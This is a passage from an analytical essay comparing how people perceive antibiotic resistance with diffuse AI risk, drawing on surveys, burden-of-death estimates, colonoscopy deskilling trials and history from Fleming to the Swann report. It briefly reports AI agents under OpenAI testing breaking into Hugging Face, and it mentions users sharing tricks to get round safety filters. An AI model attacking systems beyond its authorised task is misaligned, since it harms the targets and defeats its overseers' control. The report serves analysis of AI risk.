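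The European Commission's large opinion surveys, known as Eurobarometers, are less helpful on this question. The latest one devoted to resistance (European Commission, 2022) focuses on how people use antibiotics and what they know about them. A newer one, the EU food safety agency's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (EFSA, 2025), compares concerns, but only about food. In that survey, 36% of respondents picked antibiotic, hormone or steroid residues in meat as one of their main worries, second only to pesticides. But residues are traces of the drug itself, and a person can worry about eating them without having thought about resistant bacteria.

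None of these surveys asked people to estimate their chance of getting a resistant infection. Comparing such estimates with actual rates would be the most direct way to find out whether people underrate the risk. Reported concern depends partly on a person's estimate of the risk, but also on how much they tend to worry and how many other things they have to worry about.

### Why it seems to be someone else's problem

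The usual explanation for low personal concern comes from the Wellcome Trust's 2015 interviews. People who believed that the body, rather than bacteria, becomes resistant felt safe because they didn't think they overused antibiotics. *Antibiotic Stewardship Initiatives as Part of the UK 5-Year Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy* adopts this explanation, and a 2024 synthesis of qualitative studies describes the same reasoning.

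The explanation fits both what people say in interviews and the 53% in Jordan. But it requires people to hold two beliefs, one about how resistance works and one about their own conduct, and the second may matter more. Few people think they misuse medicine. A patient who takes what the doctor prescribes can honestly say they have done nothing wrong, even if the prescription was unnecessary.

Clinicians are a useful comparison because they have learned that bacteria become resistant. A review of studies of clinicians, by the same team as the 2015 review of public beliefs, found that they mostly thought resistance was serious but tended to attribute it to patients, other prescribers or other countries. If people who understand the biology also place the problem elsewhere, misunderstanding the biology can't be the only reason people do so. However, the clinicians were mainly talking about who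 causes resistance, and a doctor can blame other doctors without thinking her own patients are safe. The patients in the Wellcome interviews were talking about who will suffer from resistance.

Some people also see resistance as a distant problem because they think it mainly affects other countries. In *Are the public getting the message about antimicrobial resistance?*, a survey of 120 visitors to a research open day, 79% agreed that resistance was a problem in the UK, but 39% thought it was mainly a problem elsewhere. At least 18% therefore agreed with both. The two views are compatible and may both be right, because death rates from resistant infections are higher in many poorer countries.

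Krockow and colleagues' data allow a rough check on the usual explanation that people feel safe because they don't take antibiotics. If that were a strong influence, people who hadn't taken any in the past year should see less risk in "antibiotic resistance" than recent users do. In the US sample, they rated it about half a point higher, after allowing for other differences. The larger UK sample showed no clear difference. These results don't support the usual explanation, although participants were rating a term rather than their own danger.

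Some people are unconcerned simply because they have never heard of antibiotic resistance. *Antibiotic Resistance* (Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina 2025), a survey for France's national public health agency, reports that 41% of adults surveyed there in 2024 said they had never heard of it. A little over 25% thought that the body becomes resistant, far fewer than in WHO's survey. If the French figures are typical of rich countries, more people in those countries have never heard of resistance than believe that the body becomes resistant.

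Grailey and colleagues found something similar in the UK. They showed people a poster about resistance and scored them on how many of five statements they agreed with, including that resistance was urgent and that they understood what it meant. When the poster used the name "Antimicrobial Resistance – AMR", the average score was 83% for people who already knew of the concept and 59% for people who didn't. When it used "Antibiotic Resistance" instead, the average for people who didn't know of the concept was 77%. People who hadn't heard of resistance were evidently willing to take it seriously once a poster described it in words they recognised.

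### Which standard to use

Judging whether people underrate resistance requires a benchmark to compare their answers with. The obvious one is the number of people resistance kills now, which suits questions about how it ranks against other threats. By this standard people probably rank it somewhat too low, though how much too low depends on whether one uses attributable or associated deaths. Public health bodies often quote associated deaths, the larger figure, and someone who hears only that number could easily overrate the threat.

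Forecasts seem a better standard for a problem that is expected to get worse, but they have changed a great deal. Krockow and colleagues cite a prediction that AMR will overtake cancer as a leading cause of death by 2050. That prediction rests on the 2016 forecast of 10 million deaths a year, about as many as cancer already causes. The newer forecast of attributable deaths is about a fifth as high. Someone who doubted in 2021 that resistance would become deadlier than cancer would have disagreed with the experts but, on the newer figures, would probably have been right.

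Neither standard measures personal risk, which determines how worried an individual should be about their own health. That risk is low for most people in rich countries. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control estimates that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the European Union, according to RTP's *Resistência a antibióticos mata 35 mil pessoas por ano, alerta centro europeu*. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so this is roughly one death a year for every 13,000 people.

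A healthy young adult's risk is lower still. More than 70% of the health burden comes from infections caught in hospitals and other care facilities, where a healthy 25-year-old spends little time. If deaths follow the same split, fewer than 10,500 a year come from infections caught elsewhere, or about one for every 43,000 people. Many of those who die will be old or already ill. A healthy 25-year-old who isn't worried about dying of a resistant infection this year is therefore making a fairly accurate judgment.

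Concern also seems to rise with risk. In the same experiment by Grailey and colleagues, people who saw the standard term scored an average of 74% on the five statements at ages 18 to 24 and 86% at 55 and over. The team suggests that younger people may take health threats less seriously because these affect them less often. The patients in *Patient perceptions of phage therapy for diabetic foot infection*, who face a real prospect of an infection that antibiotics can't clear, were highly concerned. If the public simply failed to grasp that resistance could hurt them, one wouldn't expect those most at risk to be so aware of the danger.

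Young adults still have reasons to be more concerned than the death figures suggest. Resistance can make life miserable without killing anyone. UKHSA publicised the case of a young adult whose recurrent urinary tract infections became resistant, and who described being trapped in an endless cycle of them. Young people also take a lot of antibiotics, which temporarily raises their chance of carrying resistant bacteria. *Public knowledge and attitudes towards antibiotic use across England* (Gilham, Read and colleagues, 2025), which used the English part of the March 2024 Ipsos survey, reports that 44% of people aged 16 to 34 had taken antibiotics in the past year, compared with 32% of all respondents.

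An annual risk of death of 1 in 13,000 also adds up to about 1 in 160 over an 80-year life, if the rate stays the same. Most of that risk comes late in life, when people have more operations and hospital stays. The 25-year-old can therefore judge this year's risk correctly but still misjudge whether resistance is ever likely to matter to them.

People's reasons for thinking their risk is low also matter. Suppose two young people think so, one because she is healthy and rarely goes near a hospital, the other because he always finishes his antibiotics. They would give the same survey answer, and both would be correct. But if each needed a hip replacement at 75, she would have reason to change her mind, while he would still think he was safe. His low concern is accurate only by luck, because it comes from the mistake about transmission that surveys have found in many countries.

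The strongest version of the charge that people underrate resistance is that they feel safe for the wrong reason, because they think resistant infections mainly happen to careless people. Surveys of concern can't test this because they rarely cover people's reasons. Researchers could instead describe several people, such as a healthy student, a careful patient about to have surgery and a careless patient who avoids hospitals, and ask who is most likely to get a resistant infection. Respondents who always chose the careless patient would be making this mistake.

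People who are not very concerned about resistance personally can also want governments to act on it. The Trinity Challenge's *Deliberative Polling on Antimicrobial Resistance with Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* describes an exercise in which 2,419 citizens of six middle-income countries discussed policies on resistance after receiving balanced information. Support rose for 43 of the 45 proposals. This suggests that people had given the problem less weight than they would on reflection, although learning about workable solutions can raise support for them without changing how dangerous people think the problem is.

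The first premise of the argument about AI therefore needs to be narrower. There is fairly good evidence that people misunderstand who is at risk from resistance and why, but only weak evidence that people who have heard of it think the threat is much smaller than it is. If surveys found that people call AI a serious risk to society but worry less about themselves, their views would resemble those about antibiotic resistance, but this wouldn't establish that they were wrong about either risk.

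## Invisibility and the counting of harm

People who think resistant infections mainly happen to the careless are unlikely to learn otherwise from experience, because they see so little of the harm resistance does. The argument about AI includes the premises that this invisibility is one cause of the public's confusion and that gradual harm from AI is invisible too. But the harm from resistance is invisible in three ways, and harm from AI could be invisible in one of these ways without the others.

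The cause is hidden because people can't see bacteria with the naked eye, let alone tell a resistant cell from a susceptible one. A laboratory can detect resistance by growing bacteria from a patient's sample and exposing them to the drug, but many patients are never tested.

The victims of antibiotic resistance are hidden because their deaths are recorded under other names, such as sepsis, pneumonia or complications of surgery. If a woman with leukaemia dies of a bloodstream infection that antibiotics can't clear, her family will probably say she died of leukaemia.

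The harm done by a particular antibiotic prescription is hidden because nobody can trace a resistant infection back to it. The strain may have passed through dozens of people since the course of antibiotics that first gave it an advantage.

The invisibility of resistant bacteria is probably the least important reason people misunderstand resistance. The influenza virus is just as invisible, yet most people know that flu spreads from person to person. They have seen one member of a household start coughing and the others fall ill a few days later, and they have a name for what everyone caught. People rarely see resistance spread like that, and they may never hear the word "resistance" when somebody dies of a resistant infection.

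### How researchers count the deaths

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project uses statistics to try to count the hidden victims of antibiotic resistance. Its first worldwide estimates, in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), drew on 471 million patient records and bacterial samples.

1. How many deaths involved an infection? The team started from existing estimates of deaths from every cause in each country. It then used records that list several causes for each death to estimate how often sepsis contributed when the main cause was something else, such as cancer or an injury.
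2. What type of infection was it, such as pneumonia or a bloodstream infection?
3. Which bacterium was responsible?
4. What share of infections with that bacterium resist a given drug?
5. How much more likely is a patient to die if the infection is resistant?

To turn the answers into a number of deaths, the team used two counterfactuals, or descriptions of what would have happened otherwise. Replacing every resistant infection with a susceptible one gives the attributable deaths, while replacing it with no infection gives the associated deaths.

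Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 10,000 people are ill with the same bacterium and 4,000 of them have a resistant strain. Of these 4,000, 12% die, or 480 people, compared with 9% of those with the susceptible strain. If the 4,000 had caught the susceptible strain instead, 360 of them would have died, so 120 deaths are attributable to resistance. If they had not been infected at all, all 480 would have survived, so 480 deaths are associated with resistance.

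The study uses a general formula for the attributable share of all deaths from a bacterium. For a single type of resistance, with R as the share of infections that are resistant and RR as the relative risk of death, it is:

R(RR − 1) / [1 + R(RR − 1)]

In the example R is 0.4 and RR is 12/9, or about 1.33. The formula gives 11.8% of the 1,020 deaths, which is 120 again.

The number of associated deaths is therefore RR/(RR − 1) times the number of attributable deaths, or four times in this example, however common the resistant strain is. If resistance made an infection no deadlier, there would be no attributable deaths, but everyone who died of a resistant infection would still count as an associated death.

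| 2019 estimates | Susceptible infection instead (attributable) | No infection instead (associated) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | 1.27 million (0.91–1.71) | 4.95 million (3.62–6.57) |
| Rank among causes of death | 12th | 3rd |
| Deaths per 100,000, western sub-Saharan Africa | 27.3 | 114.8 |
| Deaths per 100,000, Australasia | 6.5 | 28.0 |

Worldwide, there are 3.9 times as many associated deaths as attributable deaths. This is roughly the ratio expected if resistant infections were, on average, about a third more likely to kill than susceptible ones. As a cause of death, resistance ranks just ahead of HIV and malaria if the counterfactual is a susceptible infection, and just behind heart disease and stroke if the counterfactual is no infection.

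The team published both totals because nobody knows which counterfactual is more accurate. If resistance disappeared, some of these patients would have caught a susceptible strain and others might have caught nothing. Evidence on MRSA, a resistant form of a common skin bacterium, suggests that resistant infections don't simply replace susceptible ones, but other bacteria may behave differently. The right total also depends on the policy. A vaccine prevents the infection altogether, so the associated deaths are a better guide to what it could achieve. Stewardship may only replace resistant bacteria with susceptible ones, which makes the attributable deaths more relevant.

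The estimates are weakest where the problem seems to be worst. Western sub-Saharan Africa has the highest estimated death rate, but the models of how often sepsis contributes to death used records of only 83 deaths from the region, compared with about 85 million from high-income North America. Only two of the region's 19 countries had any data on how much resistance raises the risk of death from an infection. The team had to assume this extra risk was the same everywhere, but it may be higher where hospitals have no second drug to try. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which had far more data on the extra risk, lowered the 2019 estimate of attributable deaths to 1.20 million and left the estimate of associated deaths almost unchanged.

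Even perfect data wouldn't identify the people who died because of resistance. In the invented example, 480 people died of a resistant infection and 120 of them would have survived a susceptible one, but no medical record could show which 120. The public therefore gets only a statistic, and a family can know that their relative had a resistant infection without knowing whether he or she would have survived a susceptible one.

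### A professional skill that may fade

People who rely on AI for part of their work may become worse at doing that part themselves. Researchers have measured this possible harm in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall.

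If the software caused the fall, the cause was only partly hidden. A hospital knows when it installed the software and can record which examinations used it, whereas a doctor can't look up which antibiotics a patient's bacteria have been exposed to. But the hospital can't see whether its doctors have become less watchful. The doctors may not notice either, because when they overlook an adenoma, the bowel looks healthy to them.

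The victims would be hard to identify. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma goes home reassured, and if she develops cancer years later, her doctors will record it simply as bowel cancer. Specialists track cancers that appear after a colonoscopy, but that category doesn't distinguish doctors who lost a skill from those who never had it.

Tracing the harm to particular examinations would be about as hard as tracing a resistant infection to a prescription. At the Polish rates, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unassisted examinations. But doctors have always missed some adenomas, so nobody could identify those 60 patients.

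Measuring this harm directly would require seeing how the same doctors would have examined the same patients if they had never used the software, which is impossible. The Polish team used the period before the software as a substitute, which works only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a reason for further research because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

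A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

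| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their polyp detection rate also looks higher after the software was removed than at the start, but the increase almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between the doctors. The three doctors who found polyps least often at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last, which would have raised the group's average even if nobody had improved.

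The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Poland, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after exposure to AI was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI was removed was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. Both results are consistent with a modest loss of skill. The Norwegian trial also did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, which a less watchful doctor might be especially likely to miss. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study of the same kind of software, calls that study's results reassuring. The evidence so far doesn't establish that doctors lose skill after using AI.

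Pedersen and colleagues took their data from Gastronet, Norway's national colonoscopy register, which records what each doctor finds. A register can reveal a fall in the number of growths found across thousands of examinations that no single doctor or patient would notice. But it counts growths rather than cancers. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody has followed patients for long enough to know whether finding more small growths with AI prevents deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* suggests that ACCEPT, a large study still under way, may provide an answer.

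### What to compare AI with

The count of deaths from resistance leaves out the lives that antibiotics save, because both counterfactuals assume the drugs exist. That is reasonable for measuring resistance, but a similar count for AI could easily mislead by leaving out benefits. For example, in one 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, software raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

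A hypothetical clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and finds adenomas in 280 patients, a rate of 28%. It then buys software and uses it in 800 of the examinations, where the rate rises to 34%. In the other 200, the rate falls to 22% because the doctors' skill has faded. The clinic now finds adenomas in 316 patients, 36 more than before, but it would have found them in another 12 if the doctors had kept their skill.

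The clinic has therefore harmed 12 patients if we compare it with one whose doctors kept their skill, but brought a net benefit to 36 if we compare it with one that never bought the software. With AI, the choice of comparison can turn a harm into a benefit, whereas with antibiotic resistance it changes only the size of the harm. Someone who isn't worried about losing skills to AI may not have noticed the 12 patients, or may have noticed them and thought the benefit worth the harm.

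AI is easier to study than resistance in one respect, because researchers can take AI away and see what happens, but they can't deliberately give patients resistant infections. They still need a record of how well people worked before AI, though, and few occupations keep anything like Gastronet. A law firm may have no measure of how well its junior lawyers read contracts unaided, and once every new lawyer has trained with AI, there will be no junior lawyers trained without it for comparison. Hospitals, by contrast, still treat both resistant and susceptible infections, so researchers can keep comparing them.

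Premise 3, that diffuse AI risk is also invisible, therefore holds fairly well for the victims and for the link between act and harm. It is less convincing for the cause, since people generally know when they are using AI, even if they can't tell how it affects them.

### Whether dramatic incidents crowd out gradual harm

In their October 2026 position paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu argue that people neglect gradual harm because it is hard to see. They call this the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis". They discuss harms that build up through repeated use but, unlike Kasirzadeh, don't require these to end in collapse, so much of what they describe is diffuse AI risk.

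They give three reasons why such harms are harder to see than a catastrophe or an obvious failure. Gradual harm has no striking moment that attracts attention. It is hard to attribute, because when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every day, the loneliness could be a cause of the habit or a result of it. It is also hard to measure, because researchers must decide which outcome to follow, for how long and against what baseline, whereas a test can directly check whether a chatbot gives a dangerous answer.

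One example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the replies may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

Li and colleagues argue that gradual harms are neglected, but they don't measure whether this happens. They cite no figures comparing the news coverage, research money or testing devoted to sudden and gradual harms. Their evidence from social media is about how repeated exposure affects users, not how much attention those effects receive. They are right that a harm can be serious without being visible, but an invisible harm can also be small or imaginary. The conflicting colonoscopy studies show that a worrying first result may not hold up.

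Unlike antibiotic resistance, AI also produces dramatic incidents with an identifiable culprit. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so investigators had a written record of what they did, whereas people investigating a death from resistance have nothing comparable.

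Such an incident could make people more alert to AI risks in general, including gradual ones, or it could persuade them that AI risk means hacking and loss of control. Li and colleagues expect vivid events to take attention away from gradual harm, but the best evidence on a similar question suggests otherwise. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms that AI already causes, such as bias. A real attack that dominates the news for weeks might have a different effect from headlines in a survey. Participants had also already heard of the harms they kept worrying about, whereas people may not have heard of a slow loss of skill.

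People could also miss gradual harm by blaming a dramatic event for it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an inquiry into the collapse would probably name the cyberattack on the power grids as the cause, much as a family names leukaemia as the cause of a death, and might overlook the years of weakening that made the attack fatal. Measuring that weakening would require comparing the collapse with the same attack on a society that AI had not weakened. The estimates of deaths from resistance are based on comparisons among hundreds of thousands of patients, but there would be only one such collapse and nothing to compare it with.

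## Delay between the warning and the harm

According to the argument about AI, people also misjudge resistance because its harm comes late. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic may not get a resistant infection for years, if ever, and by then neither she nor her doctor will connect the two. The harm to society as a whole also came late. Scientists saw bacteria resist penicillin before most people could get the drug, but such bacteria didn't become common outside hospitals until more than twenty years later.

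### From the first trials to the Swann report

Doctors knew of drug resistance before penicillin, but they disagreed about what caused it. Harlan Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a case study for the research group AI Impacts, quotes a 1931 paper on syphilis that no longer responded to an arsenic drug. The paper reported that opinion was divided over whether the cause was a change in the drug, a change in the bacterium, or "some peculiarity of the host". So specialists once took seriously an idea close to the belief that the body itself becomes resistant.

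Researchers first observed penicillin-resistant infections in 1942, during the early clinical trials. The bacterium was *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin in 1928, gave his famous warning about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. He feared that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, an "ignorant man" would take too little of it and make his microbes resistant. The Oxford Martin School's *Isolationism won't help us curb antibiotic resistance* notes that Allied physicians were already worried about resistance spreading in hospitals and air raid shelters five years before the lecture.

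Resistance first surged in hospitals, not among careless shoppers like the one Fleming described. Manufacturers did put penicillin into lozenges, toothpaste and lipstick, but doctors injected most of it in hospitals. By 1948 more than half of the *S. aureus* samples tested at one centre were resistant, according to *Using genomics to understand meticillin- and vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections*. Resistant strains were still rare outside hospitals.

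Britain restricted the sale of penicillin early, in 1947. The government consulted Fleming and three other scientists, who all thought unrestricted sale would be dangerous, and the Penicillin Act made the drug available only on prescription. One MP objected that controlling a substance that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a "novel step". The Minister of Health explained that small quantities taken over a long time could "establish in the organism a resistance to its beneficent effects", though a listener could easily have taken "the organism" to mean the patient.

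In 1953, when Britain was short of meat and foreign currency, Parliament made a large exception to the 1947 Act and allowed antibiotics in animal feed. Researchers at an American drug company had found in 1949 that small doses made farm animals grow faster, and the United States had licensed antibiotics in feed in 1951. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018), a history based on government files, shows that British officials knew about the danger. The Ministry of Health pointed out that the 1947 Act existed to prevent indiscriminate use, and the agriculture minister privately considered the change a medical experiment. Some experts called the risk to health negligible. The animal nutritionist Raphael Braude argued that if bacteria became resistant to penicillin, doctors and vets could use other antibiotics.

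Estimated sales of the new feeds rose from about 69,000 tons in 1954 to 446,000 tons in 1959. Experts were relaxed about this partly because they thought bacteria could pass resistance only to their own descendants. On that theory, resistance would stay on the farm and fade once the farmer stopped using the drug.

In 1960 the veterinary researcher Herbert Williams Smith gave evidence to a government committee. In one of his surveys, 88% of the *S. aureus* samples from the noses of vets and farmers were resistant to penicillin. Braude asked for conclusive evidence that resistant bacteria on farms had harmed anyone, and Williams Smith had none. The committee left the existing uses alone and recommended allowing antibiotic feeds for calves as well. When a harm is delayed, nobody can provide such evidence until much of the harm is already on its way, however reasonable the demand sounds.

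Research soon undermined the theory that resistance would stay on the farm. In the 1960s the bacteriologist E. S. Anderson showed that bacteria on British farms were exchanging resistance to several drugs at once through plasmids, and that a multidrug-resistant strain had caused severe food poisoning. By the late 1960s more than 80% of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in hospitals and outside them. In November 1969 the Swann committee recommended that farmers need a vet's prescription for medically important antibiotics. According to Kirchhelle's *Pharming animals* (2018), Britain adopted the restrictions in 1971, eighteen years after it had allowed antibiotic feeds.

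The length of the delay depends on which event one counts as the arrival of the harm.

| Event | Date | Time from Fleming's lecture |
|---|---|---|
| First penicillin-resistant infections | 1942 | 3 years before |
| Most samples resistant at one centre | 1948 | 3 years after |
| Deaths from resistant strains worldwide | 1950s | 5 to 14 years after |
| Over 80% of infections resistant, in and outside hospitals | Late 1960s | 20 years or more after |

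Stewart dates the change from a mostly theoretical problem to an urgent one to the late 1960s, while admitting that no clear line separates the two. For hospital patients, the problem might already have been urgent by 1950.

This long delay could explain why few people worried about resistance in 1950. It is a poor explanation for the mistakes WHO found in 2015, because by then the harm had been widespread for almost half a century. The delay between a particular course of antibiotics and a later infection could still mislead people. For the argument to work, AI would have to share this second delay.

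### How new drugs hid the loss of old ones

Penicillin lost most of its power against *S. aureus* without most patients noticing, because doctors had other drugs to give them. Streptomycin, chloramphenicol and the tetracyclines came into use within about a decade of penicillin. Bacteria became resistant to these drugs too, but researchers had good reason to expect new ones.

*Hospital Cross-Infection*, which cites work from 1958, reports that over 80% of the staphylococci from patients and nurses were resistant to penicillin, because they made an enzyme that destroys it. The paper predicts that altering penicillin so that the enzyme didn't work on it would solve the problem. Chemists soon made such a drug, methicillin, which reached British hospitals in 1959. A London laboratory then tested more than 5,000 samples of *S. aureus* and in October 1960 found three that resisted methicillin, the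 first known examples of MRSA.

The main finding of a later genetic study is its title, *Methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus emerged long before the introduction of methicillin into clinical practice*. Methicillin can't have selected for these strains before anyone used it, so older drugs such as penicillin probably did. If so, the use of penicillin had begun to make its replacement, methicillin, less effective before doctors ever prescribed it. MRSA was also slow to spread. *Molecular Basis of Non-β-Lactam Antibiotics Resistance in Staphylococcus aureus* describes it as mainly a hospital infection until the 1990s, when it spread rapidly in the community.

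Suppose a hospital gets a new antibiotic every five years, and each one works for five years before most bacteria resist it. Patients always receive a drug that works, so the hospital's death rate stays flat while its list of useless drugs grows. If the supply of new drugs stops, deaths start to rise within five years, even though resistance develops no faster than before. The hospital can't tell from its death rate how many drugs have stopped working, only whether it still has one that works.

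The supply of new antibiotics began to slow in the late 1960s. Research and press coverage of resistance, which had fallen off in the 1950s, increased sharply at about the same time. Stewart suggests that optimism about new drugs had kept interest low. The discovery that bacteria share resistance genes probably also contributed to the rise. Braude had been largely right for more than a decade, since doctors could usually use another drug.

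Improvements to AI could hide a growing problem in a similar way. In the invented clinic described earlier, doctors found adenomas in 34% of colonoscopies with software and 22% without it. Suppose a new version raises the first figure to 37%, the clinic uses it in 900 of its 1,000 examinations, and the doctors' unassisted rate falls to 18%. The clinic now finds adenomas in 351 patients a year instead of 316, even though its doctors have become worse at working alone. Managers would see only the improvement unless they looked separately at the 100 examinations without software. The decline would become apparent when the software failed or its supplier went out of business.

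The comparison is weaker for ordinary faults in AI systems. A developer can replace a faulty model on its own servers, though not copies that others have downloaded, whereas nobody can recall a resistant strain. Correcting one fault also doesn't usually weaken earlier corrections, while each course of an antibiotic helps make the drug less effective. Safety filters are a closer match because users look for ways around them and share the ones that work. A developer who blocks each known trick may keep the number of incidents low without knowing how many tricks remain.

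### Resistance in the 1940s and AI risk today

Stewart compares early efforts against antibiotic resistance with current efforts against AI risk on five features from an earlier study of nuclear weapons by Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts.

| Feature | Resistance in the 1940s | AI risk by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warning about 20 years before the problem was urgent | Similar lead time, but resistance emerged more gradually |
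| Novelty | Very new | Newer still |
| Scientific concern | Broad agreement on the problem, not on its severity | Less agreement |
| Complexity of prediction | Several fairly easy predictions | Harder predictions from less established theory |
| Feedback | Quick in the laboratory, slow for policy | Worse, though it depends on how fast AI develops |

Resistance was a new kind of danger to doctors, who weren't used to the idea that one patient's use of a drug could endanger other people. Fleming's prediction also depended on several smaller ones: that penicillin would become widely available, that someone would make a form people could swallow, that patients would misuse it, and that the misuse would favour resistant bacteria. None of these was very difficult to make for someone who followed the research, but a doctor writing in 1944 thought there was little danger because patients couldn't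 treat themselves with injections. Oral penicillin went on sale in 1951.

Stewart mostly has in mind a superhuman AI system, which nobody can study because none has existed. Some of the contrasts shrink for diffuse AI risk, which would emerge gradually, as antibiotic resistance does. It would also come from systems people already use, so researchers can get feedback from sources such as Norway's colonoscopy register. Prediction may still be harder, because nothing as well established as natural selection explains how people lose skills or trust.

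Stewart cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which 18% of machine-learning experts dismissed the alignment problem, making AI systems do what their makers intend, as unreal or unimportant. The group repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These questions were about advanced systems, so the answers are only weak evidence of how seriously researchers take diffuse risk.

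The evidence for stronger agreement in the 1940s is weak. No one surveyed bacteriologists, and the unanimous opinion Parliament heard came from four scientists. If 18% of bacteriologists had dismissed the danger, there would still be about a 45% chance (0.82⁴) that four chosen at random all took it seriously, and the government didn't choose its four at random. Agreement also led to little research. Mary Barber tracked individual resistant strains and tested restrictions on antibiotics in a hospital, but few people noticed her work.

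Stewart says it isn't clear what the evidence points to, or how strongly, but cautiously concludes that famous scientists can sometimes persuade politicians and the public to take a risk seriously, as Fleming did, and that governments can sometimes pass rules against a threat that lies mostly in the future. Stewart also concludes that financial incentives can later undo such rules, and that serious research may not begin until the problem is close.

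Stewart thinks that feedback, though slow, let policymakers avoid the worst outcome for several decades. Kirchhelle's history gives reason to doubt this, since the Swann reforms failed to reduce either total antibiotic use or resistance. New drugs may have done more than policy to prevent that outcome.

### How fast AI is changing

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI capability by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. It later cut its task-length estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months when models must succeed 80%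 of the time. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by spring 2026 the best models had reached that limit.

The committee that heard Williams Smith took two years, from 1960 to 1962. If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. With a doubling time of 196 days it grows about 13-fold, and with 89 days almost 300-fold. A similar committee on AI could therefore start by studying systems that handle one-hour tasks and report when systems can handle tasks of a week or more.

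A doubling time of a few months describes how quickly an AI ability grows, not how quickly harm from AI grows. It therefore can't be compared directly with the twenty years that passed between a warning and a harm. A fair comparison would need the time from the first credible warning of, say, lost medical skills to their widespread loss. Nobody knows how long that takes, and the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear whether the loss is happening at all.

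Penicillin went from its first human trials to supplying the Allied armies in about three years, but resistance took two decades to become common outside hospitals. Resistance spread because more people and animals took the drug, not because the drug became more powerful. Diffuse harm from AI would also depend on how many people use the systems and for what, so it could grow for years after the systems had stopped improving. Better systems might also do less harm, for instance by making fewer mistakes.

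Rapid progress makes a slow harm harder to study. Penicillin remained the same substance for decades, so researchers could add each year's results to the last. A study that follows doctors for five years after they start using an AI tool may describe a version of the tool that no hospital still uses.

### Whether the harm can be undone

A delayed harm matters less if people can reverse it once they notice it. Resistance seems to fade within an individual patient. The studies of individual prescribing described earlier found a much weaker effect on resistance in urinary bacteria over twelve months than over two.

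Scientists once hoped that whole populations of resistant bacteria would become sensitive again. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could regain their sensitivity to penicillin after contact with sensitive strains. She concluded that resistance was reversible and that the most pessimistic forecasts needed to be reconsidered.

The British farm restrictions of 1971 might have tested this. According to Kirchhelle, internal government studies showed by the mid-1970s that the restrictions had failed to reduce resistance, but officials kept the studies private and went on recommending the policy abroad. Antibiotic use had dipped only briefly before it rose again, partly because vets prescribed higher doses of the restricted drugs. The policy's failure therefore doesn't show what would happen if use really fell.

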